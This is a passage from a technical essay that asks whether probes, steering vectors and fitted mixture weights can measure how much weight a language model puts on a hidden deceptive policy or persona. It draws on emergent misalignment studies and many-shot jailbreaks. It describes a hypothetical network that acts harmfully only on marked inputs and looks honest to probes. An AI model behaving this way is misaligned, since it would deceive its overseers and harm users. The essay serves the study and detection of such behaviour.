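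The questionnaires can't distinguish these explanations, because Bigelow and colleagues set the probability of the persona's answer equal to the probability of the persona. The explanations predict different results if the persona gives an answer only some of the time. Suppose the persona gives the answer with probability 0.8, the alternative gives it with probability 0.1, and the persona starts with a weight of 0.01.

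| Shift in log-odds | Chance of the answer if steering changes the persona's weight | Chance of the answer if steering changes the answer's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 9.2 | 0.79 | 0.999 |

A mixture can't give the answer more often than the persona would, so 0.8 is the ceiling. Questions on which the persona is undecided would therefore test the second condition directly. Bigelow and colleagues chose questionnaires on which they expected the models to reach nearly 100%, so they could observe the full rise but not this ceiling.

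Even if the persona's weight changes, calling the change a new prior is a matter of interpretation, because a clue that appeared in every prompt would also add the same amount to the log-odds each time. The experiments support adding the terms more strongly than they support interpreting one as a prior and the other as evidence.

### An activation has no fixed scale

Converting an activation of 2 along a persona's direction into a probability requires measuring a and b. If b is −4.6, the activation gives a probability of about 3% when a is 0.5 and about 35% when a is 2. Someone could also double the activation and halve the parameters that multiply it, leaving every output unchanged. The raw activation therefore fails the sixth condition, as a sparse gate does, although a probability calculated from it could stay the same.

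The linear relation also held only within limits. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were steering strengths between −3 and 3 on the first three questionnaires and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved back towards chance (50%), even after many examples, whereas in a mixture, raising a persona's prior towards 1 would make its answers increasingly dominant. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

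A probe, a simple map fitted to predict a quantity from activations, has its own errors. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or angry the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations on the story alone, before any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw predictions were systematically biased, so the researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases.

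An error of 0.09 is acceptable for following the mood of a story but is nine times D's weight in Network A. The ratings are also not probabilities in the sense needed here. A reader can be certain that a story is slightly sad, and ratings for different emotions need not sum to 1 because a story can be happy and sad at once.

Steering for one emotion also affected others. Increasing sadness also increased anger and reduced happiness, and the effects tended to be larger between emotions that the model treated as similar. By contrast, changing only one hypothesis's prior leaves the relative weights of the others the same. Suppose three personas have weights of 0.01, 0.33 and 0.66, and an intervention raises the first to 0.5. The other two must fall to about 0.17 and 0.33, which keeps their ratio at 1 to 2. If the intervention also changes that ratio, it has changed more than the first persona's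 prior.

Many persona directions probably overlap in this way too, although the formula for steering assumes that different concepts have nearly independent directions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted directions for 275 personas and found that much of their variation lies in a few dimensions.

Finally, the effect of a given steering strength depends on the steering method. In *Stories in Space*, adding a probe's direction at one layer barely changed the ratings because later layers undid the change, so the researchers had to intervene across seven layers. But a vector made from the difference between average activations worked at a single layer.

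### Beliefs about the input

The main objection, which would hold even if a probe were perfectly calibrated, is that the network in the hidden-process experiments estimates something about its input. A transformer that gives state B of Mess3 a probability of 0.593 doesn't contain three policies, the second of which has a 59.3% share of control. Agarwal and colleagues similarly say that the posterior in their own result is over the task's hidden variables, and they don't claim one over the network's parameters.

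Network B shows how misleading this confusion could be. To choose between H and D, B must estimate the probability that the current input is marked. An accurate estimate would be close to 0 on ordinary inputs and close to 1 on marked ones, and evidence in the input would change it by Bayes's rule. Raising it artificially would make B act harmfully, so it would also pass a test for a causal effect. But B as a whole follows the deceptive rule, and its weight on that rule is 1. Someone who mistook the estimate for that weight would read a value near 0 on every training input and conclude that the network was almost certainly honest.

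The opposite problem arises in Network A, where D really does have a weight of 0.01. If A redraws its policy every time, this weight is the same on all inputs, so there is no variation for a regression to match with activations. The constant c in the regression formula would predict the weight perfectly without any activations, so the usual measure of fit would be meaningless.

If A instead conditions on its own actions, the weight varies with what A has done on marked inputs. A probe could then track the weight, but fitting the probe would require marked inputs. A steering vector requires them too, because someone has to collect examples in which D and H behave differently and subtract their average activations. These methods are therefore better for measuring a known deceptive policy than for discovering an unknown one.

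A posterior about the input also uses different evidence from the weight in the argument about deception. It usually starts over with each conversation, whereas D's weight should reflect all the training data. The closest counterpart to D's weight in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is b, the persona's log-odds before any examples or steering, which can carry over from training to every new conversation. But they estimated b by fitting their formula to the models' answers, rather than reading it from an activation.

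### When the belief is about the speaker

The objection is weaker for personas. A language model that continues a text has to infer who is writing it, and the inferred writer affects the next words. If it is uncertain between an honest and a deceptive writer, the best prediction is

P(y | text) = P(honest | text) p_honest(y | text) + P(deceptive | text) p_deceptive(y | text)

When a program samples the model's output and uses it as an answer, this prediction becomes behaviour. The probability that the writer is deceptive is then also the weight of the deceptive policy, so this belief about the input would equal the policy's share of control over the answer.

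*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives reasons to think that AI assistants work somewhat like this. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users of the finished system mostly interact with this character. If the model instead started each conversation with a weight of 0.01 on a deceptive character, and that character and the honest one behaved like D and H, the system would be the version of Network A that conditions on its own actions.

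There is some evidence of such updating. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how surprising text in the style of three characters other than the Assistant was to a model. The opening tokens were much more surprising without a prompt naming the character than with one, but over the next several dozen tokens the average surprise fell towards the level seen with the prompt. The paper's Bayesian interpretation, which it calls speculative, is that the model starts with a strong prior on the Assistant and shifts towards the other character as evidence accumulates.

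The measure is a running average, so it would fall even if all the extra log loss came from the first few tokens. The total would give a more exact test, because in a true mixture the total extra log loss can't exceed −ln of the character's prior weight, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. If the total rose past 4.6, the prior weight would have to be less than 0.01. If it rose without limit, the model would not be a mixture that included this character.

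A persona's posterior can be its share of control only if it also concerns the speaker whose words the network is producing. An assistant helping someone reply to a swindler should be confident that the swindler is dishonest without becoming dishonest itself. Ehrlich and colleagues' transformer shows that a network can hold separate beliefs about two agents. A probe trained to recognise deceptive writers in general might respond to the swindler, and its reading would then be a poor guide to how the assistant will act.

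Steering experiments suggest the same difference. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared sources of steering vectors in three models and four kinds of task. Strong vectors came from activations at the point where the model was about to produce or continue the desired behaviour. Whether the behaviour appeared in the text did not explain how well a vector worked. A direction taken from descriptions of deception could therefore be a poor guide to a deceptive policy.

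The inferred character also does not always determine the whole output. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed language models in story worlds and compared each character's choices with what the model did without the persona. The models stayed in character throughout, but on three choices in four, the model's default was already acceptable for the persona. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the persona. Each choice reflected the model's own tendencies as well as the assigned character.

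This breaks the equality between the two numbers. Suppose a model assigns a posterior weight of 0.99 to speaking as a ruthless character who would act harmfully with probability 0.9, but the model's own caution reduces this probability to 0.2 whenever it plays the part. The persona's posterior is still 0.99, but the chance of harm is about 0.2 instead of the 0.89 that the character's description suggests. Redefining the component as "this model playing the character" restores the mixture formula, but then the component's behaviour has to be measured in that model. The formula gives no protection if the harm comes from the model's own tendencies. For example, an honest character could have a weight of 0.99 while a switch outside all the personas changed the network's behaviour on marked inputs.

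## Whether training shifts weight between personas

If several characters can shape an assistant's answers, their weights at the start of a conversation must come from training. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, explains how training might set them. In pre-training, the first phase, a model learns to predict text of all kinds and so acquires a distribution over the characters who could have written it, some of whom are candidates for the Assistant. Post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant, updates this distribution using each training conversation as evidence. A character gains weight if it would have given the trained reply and loses weight otherwise.

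After training, the model still has a distribution over personas, so a prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues say "many-shot jailbreaks" work because a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that it obeys all such requests.

Taken literally, this is Bayes's rule applied to personas. Suppose a malicious persona starts with a weight of 0.01 and an honest one with 0.99. When asked for ordinary code, the malicious persona adds a security flaw with probability 0.9 and the honest one with probability 0.01. One training example with a flaw multiplies the odds on the malicious persona by 90 and raises its weight to 0.48. A second raises it to 0.99. But if the prompt had asked for flawed code, both personas would have supplied it, and the weight would have stayed at 0.01. Developers use a method of this kind, called inoculation prompting.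 Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code does not become broadly harmful if the training prompts request the flaws.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) is roughly the same as conditioning a probability distribution. If it were, the fine-tuned model would be the old predictor with new weights on its old hypotheses about where a text comes from. In their looser account, post-training can also teach the Assistant new skills and refine its character, so the hypotheses can change along with their weights.

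Some of their evidence fits the strict view well. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into many separate features, usually still works on a post-trained model if researchers fitted it to the pre-trained version. Post-trained models also tend to write like pre-trained ones outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only a request for a poem about cats, with no conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file.

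*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pre-training and still steer the finished model. The paper describes post-training as tuning a persona's volume. This supports the idea that post-training reuses existing representations, but one persona's volume can rise without any other's falling, which is impossible for weights that must sum to 1.

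A coin-flip experiment counts against the strict view that training only reweights personas. The text, written in the user's turn, said that a coin would decide between a simple probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pre-trained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Evidence about the Assistant's character is no reason to expect a user's coin to land the way the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but that would change the other components rather than reweight them.

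Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, although the list was not part of a conversation. Post-training also creates a few features that the pre-trained model lacks. In one study, these were under 1% of the total, and many of them related to refusals or the chat format.

### Emergent misalignment

The best test of the persona selection model is a surprising effect of fine-tuning that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In 2025 they trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On the persona account, insecure code is evidence for a malicious author, who would also be malicious on other topics.

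Suppose training only moves weight between a fixed malicious persona M and a fixed Assistant A. The rate of harmful answers to question q is then

r(q) = w p_M(q) + (1 − w) p_A(q)

with the same w for every question. M can gain only what A loses. A feature in the activations has no such limit and could simply grow. If training altered the characters themselves, p_M and p_A would change as well as w.

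Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned separate versions of the model on sets of 6,000 wrong answers, each from a single area such as health, law or car maintenance, and every version became broadly misaligned. With a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, they compared activations before and after training on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

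This is good evidence that training uses an existing representation of bad characters. It is weaker evidence that training shifts a share of weight to one persona, because the misaligned models differed in their kinds of bad behaviour and none matched the profile that any single feature produced. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

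*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning raised features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass restrictions, and lowered features for refusal and for the Assistant's identity. These changes look like a transfer of weight, but activations have no common scale, so nobody can check whether the gains and losses balance. How much a feature rose also did not predict how strongly steering with it caused misalignment, so the rise can't serve as the persona's share of the weight.

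### Mixed data and re-alignment

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. What Bayes's rule predicts for these mixtures depends on whether one persona wrote all the answers or each answer had its own author. The table uses the two personas from the coding example.

| Share of insecure examples | Weight of M if one persona wrote everything | Best-fitting weight of M with a new draw for each example |
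|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0 | 0.045 |
| 25% | almost 0 | 0.27 |
| 75% | almost 1 | 0.83 |
| 100% | almost 1 | 1 |

With a single author the weight jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at about 34% insecure examples.

In the experiment, mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and at 75% for code. The threshold resembles the single-author column, but the mild misalignment does not, unless M itself behaves badly only occasionally. The toxic persona feature was already much more active at 5% incorrect answers, when measured misalignment was still 0%. Perhaps the persona had gained a small weight that the evaluation missed. Or the feature's activation may follow the log-odds of misaligned answers, which can rise from −12 to −8 while the probability stays below 0.1%. In that case, the activation could grow without any persona having a share of the weight.

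Re-alignment is harder to explain as Bayesian updating. After training on 6,000 insecure examples, GPT-4o needed only 120 secure ones to become almost completely aligned again. Under Bayes's rule, each secure example would have to count 50 times as much as an insecure one to undo the change, but with the two personas above it would count about half as much. Training here seems to follow recent data, as a gate learned by gradient descent would, and it fails the third condition by a wide margin. Training on 120 examples of correct health advice, a different area, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, so whatever changed was at least shared between areas.

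### Removing a persona during training

If misalignment depends on a persona that exists before fine-tuning, blocking that persona should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the unmodified model the same response twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four subject areas.

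Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

The experiment shows that misalignment needs these directions to form, which favours an existing representation over one built from scratch. But the model with the directions removed also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so Nadaf couldn't tell whether the intervention had removed a malicious persona or the ability to portray bad characters. Removing the same directions only after training reduced misalignment by just 36%. If the directions carried M's entire weight, removing them at either stage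 should have eliminated misalignment.

Nadaf also reports a result from Drake and Eberstadt that bears more directly on updating. They steered a smaller model away from its misaligned persona during fine-tuning, and misalignment afterwards rose from 24% to 51%. Under Bayes's rule, lowering the persona's log-odds during training should make no difference once the steering stops, because the evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds either way. Gradient descent instead keeps changing the parameters until the model fits the data, so it compensates for the steering, and the compensation remains after the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt ran only one training run per condition, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

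### Harmful answers, aligned self-descriptions

A persona's traits should appear together. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each, and had it choose 150 times whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

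Three of the models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, behaved in line with the persona account, picking the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. The other three, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, picked the aligned description every time. But the model trained on security advice gave a harmful answer in at least one of the ten runs for 97% of the questions. If the runs were independent, at least about 30% of its answers must have been harmful.

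For the security model, M would then need a weight of roughly 0.3 or more, assuming that the Assistant rarely gives harmful answers. If M recognised itself as misaligned, the model should have picked the misaligned description about 45 times in 150, but it never did. The weight account could still be right if M is a persona that does harm and calls itself aligned. M would then be more like the deceptive policy D than an openly malicious character. But on another test, the security, legal and code models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did, which doesn't fit well with a persona that consistently lies about being aligned.

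Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for the two sets of traits were nearly at right angles in every model. This suggests that training strengthens separate features by different amounts rather than moving weight between whole personas. An account with a separate weighted persona for each combination of traits would have so many personas that it could fit almost any result, which the fifth condition is meant to prevent.

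### Changes in the personas themselves

Even a correct weight would be misleading if the character it was attached to had changed. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They had four models play 100 personas and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before. Across the four models, a measure of how consistently a persona gave the same answer fell by 75% on average. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 48% of its answers, and the consistency measure fell by 60% on average, so much of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

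A mixture could produce some of this pattern without any change in its components. If the model sometimes answered as the tour guide and sometimes as a malicious character, its ratings would also become more extreme and less consistent. But when Costa and Vicente had the original models play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness dropped, whereas they stayed high in most models trained on insecure code. Adding more of those toxic characters to the mixture can't explain why the ratings stayed high.

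Costa and Vicente also measured how many independent directions the activations for 1,000 personas used in one Qwen model. Moving all the personas equally far towards a dark character would leave this number unchanged. In the last layer, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. This is the clearest evidence that the personas themselves change, though the activation analysis used one training run of each kind. Costa and Vicente accept that weight may move between personas at the same time.

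### How misalignment spreads between subjects

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, such as medicine, and varied the training settings. They compared how often the trained behaviour appeared in that subject and in others.

The two rates were closely related after a probit transformation, which turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (2.3% becomes −2, 50% becomes 0). For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and makers lay close to the same straight line, with an R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 cases. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery. Changing the amount of training mostly moved a model along the line.

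A single quantity that rises with training would explain this, and a persona's weight is an obvious candidate. If the weight is that quantity, the mixture formula predicts a straight line when the rates themselves are plotted against each other, because both are linear in w. But a probit line is usually curved when plotted in ordinary percentages. The table compares an invented probit line (slope 0.6, intercept −1) with a mixture that has the same end points.

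| Rate inside the training subject | Rate outside it, probit line | Rate outside it, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 16% | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 16% | 30% |
| 84% | 34% | 50% |
| 97.7% | 58% | 58% |

A good probit fit doesn't rule out a straight line in the rates, particularly if most models' rates fall within a narrow range. For flattery, the rates inside and outside the training subject were roughly equal, so the probit fit and the straight line coincide. Finding which of the two shapes fits the unsafe answers would directly test whether fixed personas are exchanging weight.

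The same study has a stronger argument against fixed personas. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for unsafe do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects they tested for unsafe behaviour. If M and A stayed the same and only w changed, the choice of layers could affect how far a model moved along the line but not the line itself. Training the last layers must therefore change something narrower than the weight of a whole persona.

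*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also links the spread of misalignment to subject matter. The paper measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations, and this distance predicted how harmful the answers were after training. According to Costa and Vicente, distance and harm are related differently when a model is prompted to play an evil persona. If training had caused a general switch to an evil character, the relationship should have been the same in both cases.

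### What a weight of 1% would predict

A persona with a weight of 0.01 at the start of each conversation could raise the rate of harmful first answers to any question by at most one percentage point. The highest rate on any question therefore sets a minimum for the persona's weight, w. In Nadaf's fine-tuned model, the rate was zero on some questions and nearly half on others, with an average of 27.7%. If one persona was responsible, its weight was close to 0.5 or higher, and it gave harmless first answers to the questions with a rate of zero.

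Harmful answers should cluster within a conversation. Suppose persona M answers harmfully with probability 0.9 and persona A with probability 0.001. After one harmful answer, M's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.90, and the chance that the next answer is harmful is 81%. A feature that only adds a constant to the log-odds of each answer would leave that chance at about 1%. Asking several questions in one conversation could distinguish a persona from a general tendency to answer harmfully, if the researchers also controlled for the model copying the style of its earlier answers.

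Such a persona would be easy to miss. If the model answered each of Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts once, there would be a 64% chance that the persona appeared in none of the answers. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 300 separate conversations. These figures assume that the persona appears on ordinary questions, whereas one that acted like D would appear only on marked ones.

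Its weight should also be easy to raise. In the coding example, two insecure answers were enough to raise a weight from 0.01 to 0.99. Real examples might provide far less evidence, but someone could measure how much.

### Likelihood ratios during fine-tuning

None of these experiments compares the change in a persona's log-odds with the likelihood ratios of the training examples. Nadaf came close by calculating the first step of training on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the teaching version did, on 69% of the groups of test prompts, which is the direction Bayes's rule predicts. But the difference was about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a step of training on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than a step on insecure code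 did. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the teaching version.

A method for selecting training data comes nearer to using the ratio itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies it to pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt x. With s as a prompt that describes a persona, each pair receives the score

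ln [p(y⁺ | x, s) / p(y⁻ | x, s)] − ln [p(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁻ | x)]

A pair's score is the amount by which the persona raises the log-odds of the preferred answer. Training on the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores strengthened the persona's trait in every model tested, including models other than the one used to compute the scores. So training on examples that favour a persona moves a model towards it, even when the examples look unrelated to its trait. The experiment doesn't establish that the movement equals the sum of the scores.

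*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the most influential ones depend on the model. Likelihood ratios would also differ between examples and models, so the next step would be to check whether the influential examples have the highest ratios. The evidence that models compare likelihoods under different personas is better for reading than for training. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a model playing a distinctive character had to judge whether it had written a text. Its answers varied with how surprising the text was to that character relative to the Assistant. That evidence is correlational, and no parameters change while a model reads.

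In a direct test, researchers would first compute each training example's log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the answer is when the original model plays M than when it plays A. They would then train the model on increasing numbers of examples and estimate w from questions on which the two personas' answer rates are known. If training follows Bayes's rule, the log-odds of M should rise by exactly the sum of the ratios. Estimating w separately from several questions would also check the mixture formula, because every question should give the same value.

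## Blend weights fitted to outputs

Estimating a persona's weight from several questions, as in the test just described, is one case of a general method. A researcher writes down the component predictors in advance, records the network's outputs on many inputs, and finds the weights that bring the predictors' weighted average closest to those outputs. The researcher doesn't need access to the network's parameters or activations. The fitted weights always meet the first condition, because the fitting program tries only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1.

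If two predictors give an output the probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the network gives it p, the weight on predictor 1 is

w = (p − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

With many outputs, one weight rarely matches them all, and the best compromise in the least-squares sense is

w = [sum of (p − p₂)(p₁ − p₂)] / [sum of (p₁ − p₂)²]

An input on which the two predictors nearly agree hardly affects the result.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) applied this method to small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. The paper defined four algorithms in advance. Two work out which training chains probably produced the sequence and average those chains' predictions. The other two estimate the next state's probabilities from the sequence alone. In each group, one algorithm counts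 single states and the other counts pairs of neighbouring states. Weighted averages of the four algorithms' predictions matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. The weights shifted from one algorithm to another during training, even while the loss fell smoothly.

Weights fitted on sequences from the training chains also predicted how well the networks would do on new chains, including cases where performance improved and later got worse. Anyone worried about D would want this kind of forecast, which uses behaviour on familiar inputs to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. It was possible here because the four algorithms already make different predictions on the training chains.

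### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why such weights change. They trained small transformers on three kinds of task and compared each network with a memorising predictor, which assumes that every sequence comes from a task seen in training, and a generalising predictor, which assumes that it could come from any task of the same kind.

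In the simplest experiment, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and the network has to predict the next ball drawn. Suppose training contained only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and a new sequence starts with two red balls. The memorising predictor gives the two urns weights of 0.953 and 0.047, so it gives red a probability of 0.867. The generalising predictor, which initially treats all proportions as equally likely, gives red a probability of 0.75. A network that gave red a probability of 0.785 would have a fitted weight of 0.30 on memorising.

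The other two experiments have the same structure. In linear regression, the network receives pairs of inputs and noisy outputs and must predict the output for a new input. The memorising predictor averages over the regression formulas used in training, while the generalising predictor estimates a formula from the pairs. In classification, the network receives labelled items and must label a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor compares the copy with the items stored from training and does not use the rest of the sequence. The generalising predictor compares the copy with the items in the sequence and uses their labels.

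Both predictors are themselves Bayesian mixtures, so this account has weights at two levels. The weights on individual urns reset with each sequence. The weight on memorising as a whole comes from training and applies to every sequence, so it is a much closer counterpart to D's weight.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised early in training and memorised later.

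### A formula for the weight

Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the network's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their posterior probabilities. They derive this formula for the weight on memorising:

log-odds of memorising = γN^(1 − α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training data minus the memorising predictor's. An ideal Bayesian learner would multiply ΔL by the amount of data. Neural networks use their data less efficiently, so γN^(1 − α) stands for the effective amount of data.

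K is the length in bits of a predictor's program, including any stored data such as a table of urns. The researchers estimated it by running the code and data through four standard compressors and taking the smallest result. A predictor's prior is proportional to 2^(−K^β), which is the usual prior on program length when β is 1. The formula therefore has a loss term that grows with training and a complexity term that stays fixed.

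As an invented example, suppose the memorising program takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one takes 2,500, with α = β = 0.5, γ = 1 and ΔL = 0.1. The complexity term is then ln 2 × (100 − 50) ≈ 34.7.

| Training steps | Loss term | Log-odds of memorising | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 30.0 | −4.7 | 0.009 |
| 110,000 | 33.2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 120,000 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 135,000 | 36.7 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
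| 160,000 | 40.0 | 5.3 | 0.995 |

The simpler strategy dominates until the accumulated difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity. Halving ΔL would delay the crossover from about 120,000 steps to about 480,000. As ΔL approaches zero, the crossover time grows without limit. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the network would then keep generalising however long it trained.

If ΔL is exactly zero, the loss term disappears and only complexity separates the two strategies. In the example, the weight on memorising would stay at about 2^−50 forever. The same applies to H and D, so here the formula agrees with the exact mixture, in which only the prior separates them.

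### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ separately for each grid of training lengths and numbers of tasks, using the network's outputs on 80% of the combinations and keeping the rest for testing. They did this for 72 grids, each covering 11 training runs. The grids differed in network width, sequence length and task size.

| Experiment | Measure of fit to the network's outputs | Average fit | Correlation of the predicted weight with the network's position between the predictors |
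|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column compares the formula's weight with a direct measurement, not used in the fit, of how close the network's outputs were to each predictor's. Fitting a separate weight for every combination, as in the study of Markov chains, would have required over 900 numbers for many of the grids. The formula requires only three, and it also predicts combinations it was not fitted to. This is much better evidence that the weight follows a law than a close fit with free weights would be.

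The three constants also account for several departures from Bayes's rule. Without α, the formula predicted that memorising would take over much too quickly, and without β it penalised complexity far too heavily. In the invented example, the first 30,000 steps add as much to the log-odds as the next 90,000, although each step has the same expected likelihood ratio. The third condition, that evidence changes the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by the ratio of their likelihoods, therefore holds only after a discount estimated from the network's behaviour.

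The weight on memorising also tended to level off below 1, whereas Bayes's rule would take it to 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the predicted curve, but in linear regression this worked when the learning rate rose during the first 500 steps and failed when it rose during the first 5,000. A small remaining weight on the other strategy could therefore reflect the training schedule rather than a small posterior probability.

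### A posterior over classes of functions

Fitting the weight is a stricter test when researchers can calculate what it should be. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained transformers on sequences that each reveal a hidden function on 16 symbols, one input and output at a time. Half of the hidden functions are rotations, which add the same number to every input, wrapping from 15 back to 0. The other half are arbitrary one-to-one mappings, of which there are about 2 × 10^13.

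The first pair has a probability of 1/16 under either class, so it provides no evidence. If the function is a rotation, the first pair determines all the others, and the second has a probability of 1. Under an arbitrary mapping the second pair has a probability of 1/15 and the third 1/14. As long as the pairs fit a rotation, Bayes's rule gives

| Pairs seen | Likelihood ratio for a rotation | Posterior weight of rotations |
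|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 15 × 14 = 210 | 0.995 |

To read a weight from the network, Dalal and colleagues use the probability p that it gives to the output a rotation would produce. An arbitrary mapping gives each of the u unused outputs a probability of 1/u, so the weight of rotations is

w = (p − 1/u) / (1 − 1/u)

After two pairs, 14 outputs are unused. A Bayesian mixture gives the rotation's output a probability of 0.942, which the formula converts back to a weight of 0.938 on rotations. If the network gave that output a probability of 0.80 instead, its weight on rotations would be 0.785.

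Any p between 1/14 and 1 gives a valid weight, so a single reading is no evidence that the network is a mixture. The evidence comes from comparing the readings with the exact posterior as pairs arrive, and the network's uncertainty with the exact value. Agarwal and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so experiments on it can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also warns that a good average loss doesn't establish Bayesian behaviour, and it tests how predictions change when researchers alter the source of the data.

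A transformer with 2.8 million parameters passed this test for several classes. Its average error in the weight was 0.04 for rotations and 0.004 for pair swaps, which are functions that return to the starting symbol when applied twice. The error was 0.001 when the network had to distinguish pair swaps from functions that move symbols in cycles of three, where neither class contains the other. When a pair contradicted a rotation that had seemed nearly certain, the network's uncertainty jumped in a single step, as it does in the exact posterior.

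Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence. For rotations and multiplication, a header at the start showed the order of the symbols. Pair swaps and cycles need no header, because relabelling doesn't affect them. This table gives the average error in the network's uncertainty, in bits.

| Classes compared | Symbols with fixed meanings | Symbols relabelled in every sequence |
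|---|---|---|
| Rotations and arbitrary mappings | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication and arbitrary mappings | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Pair swaps and arbitrary mappings | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pair swaps and cycles of three | 0.077 | 0.076 |

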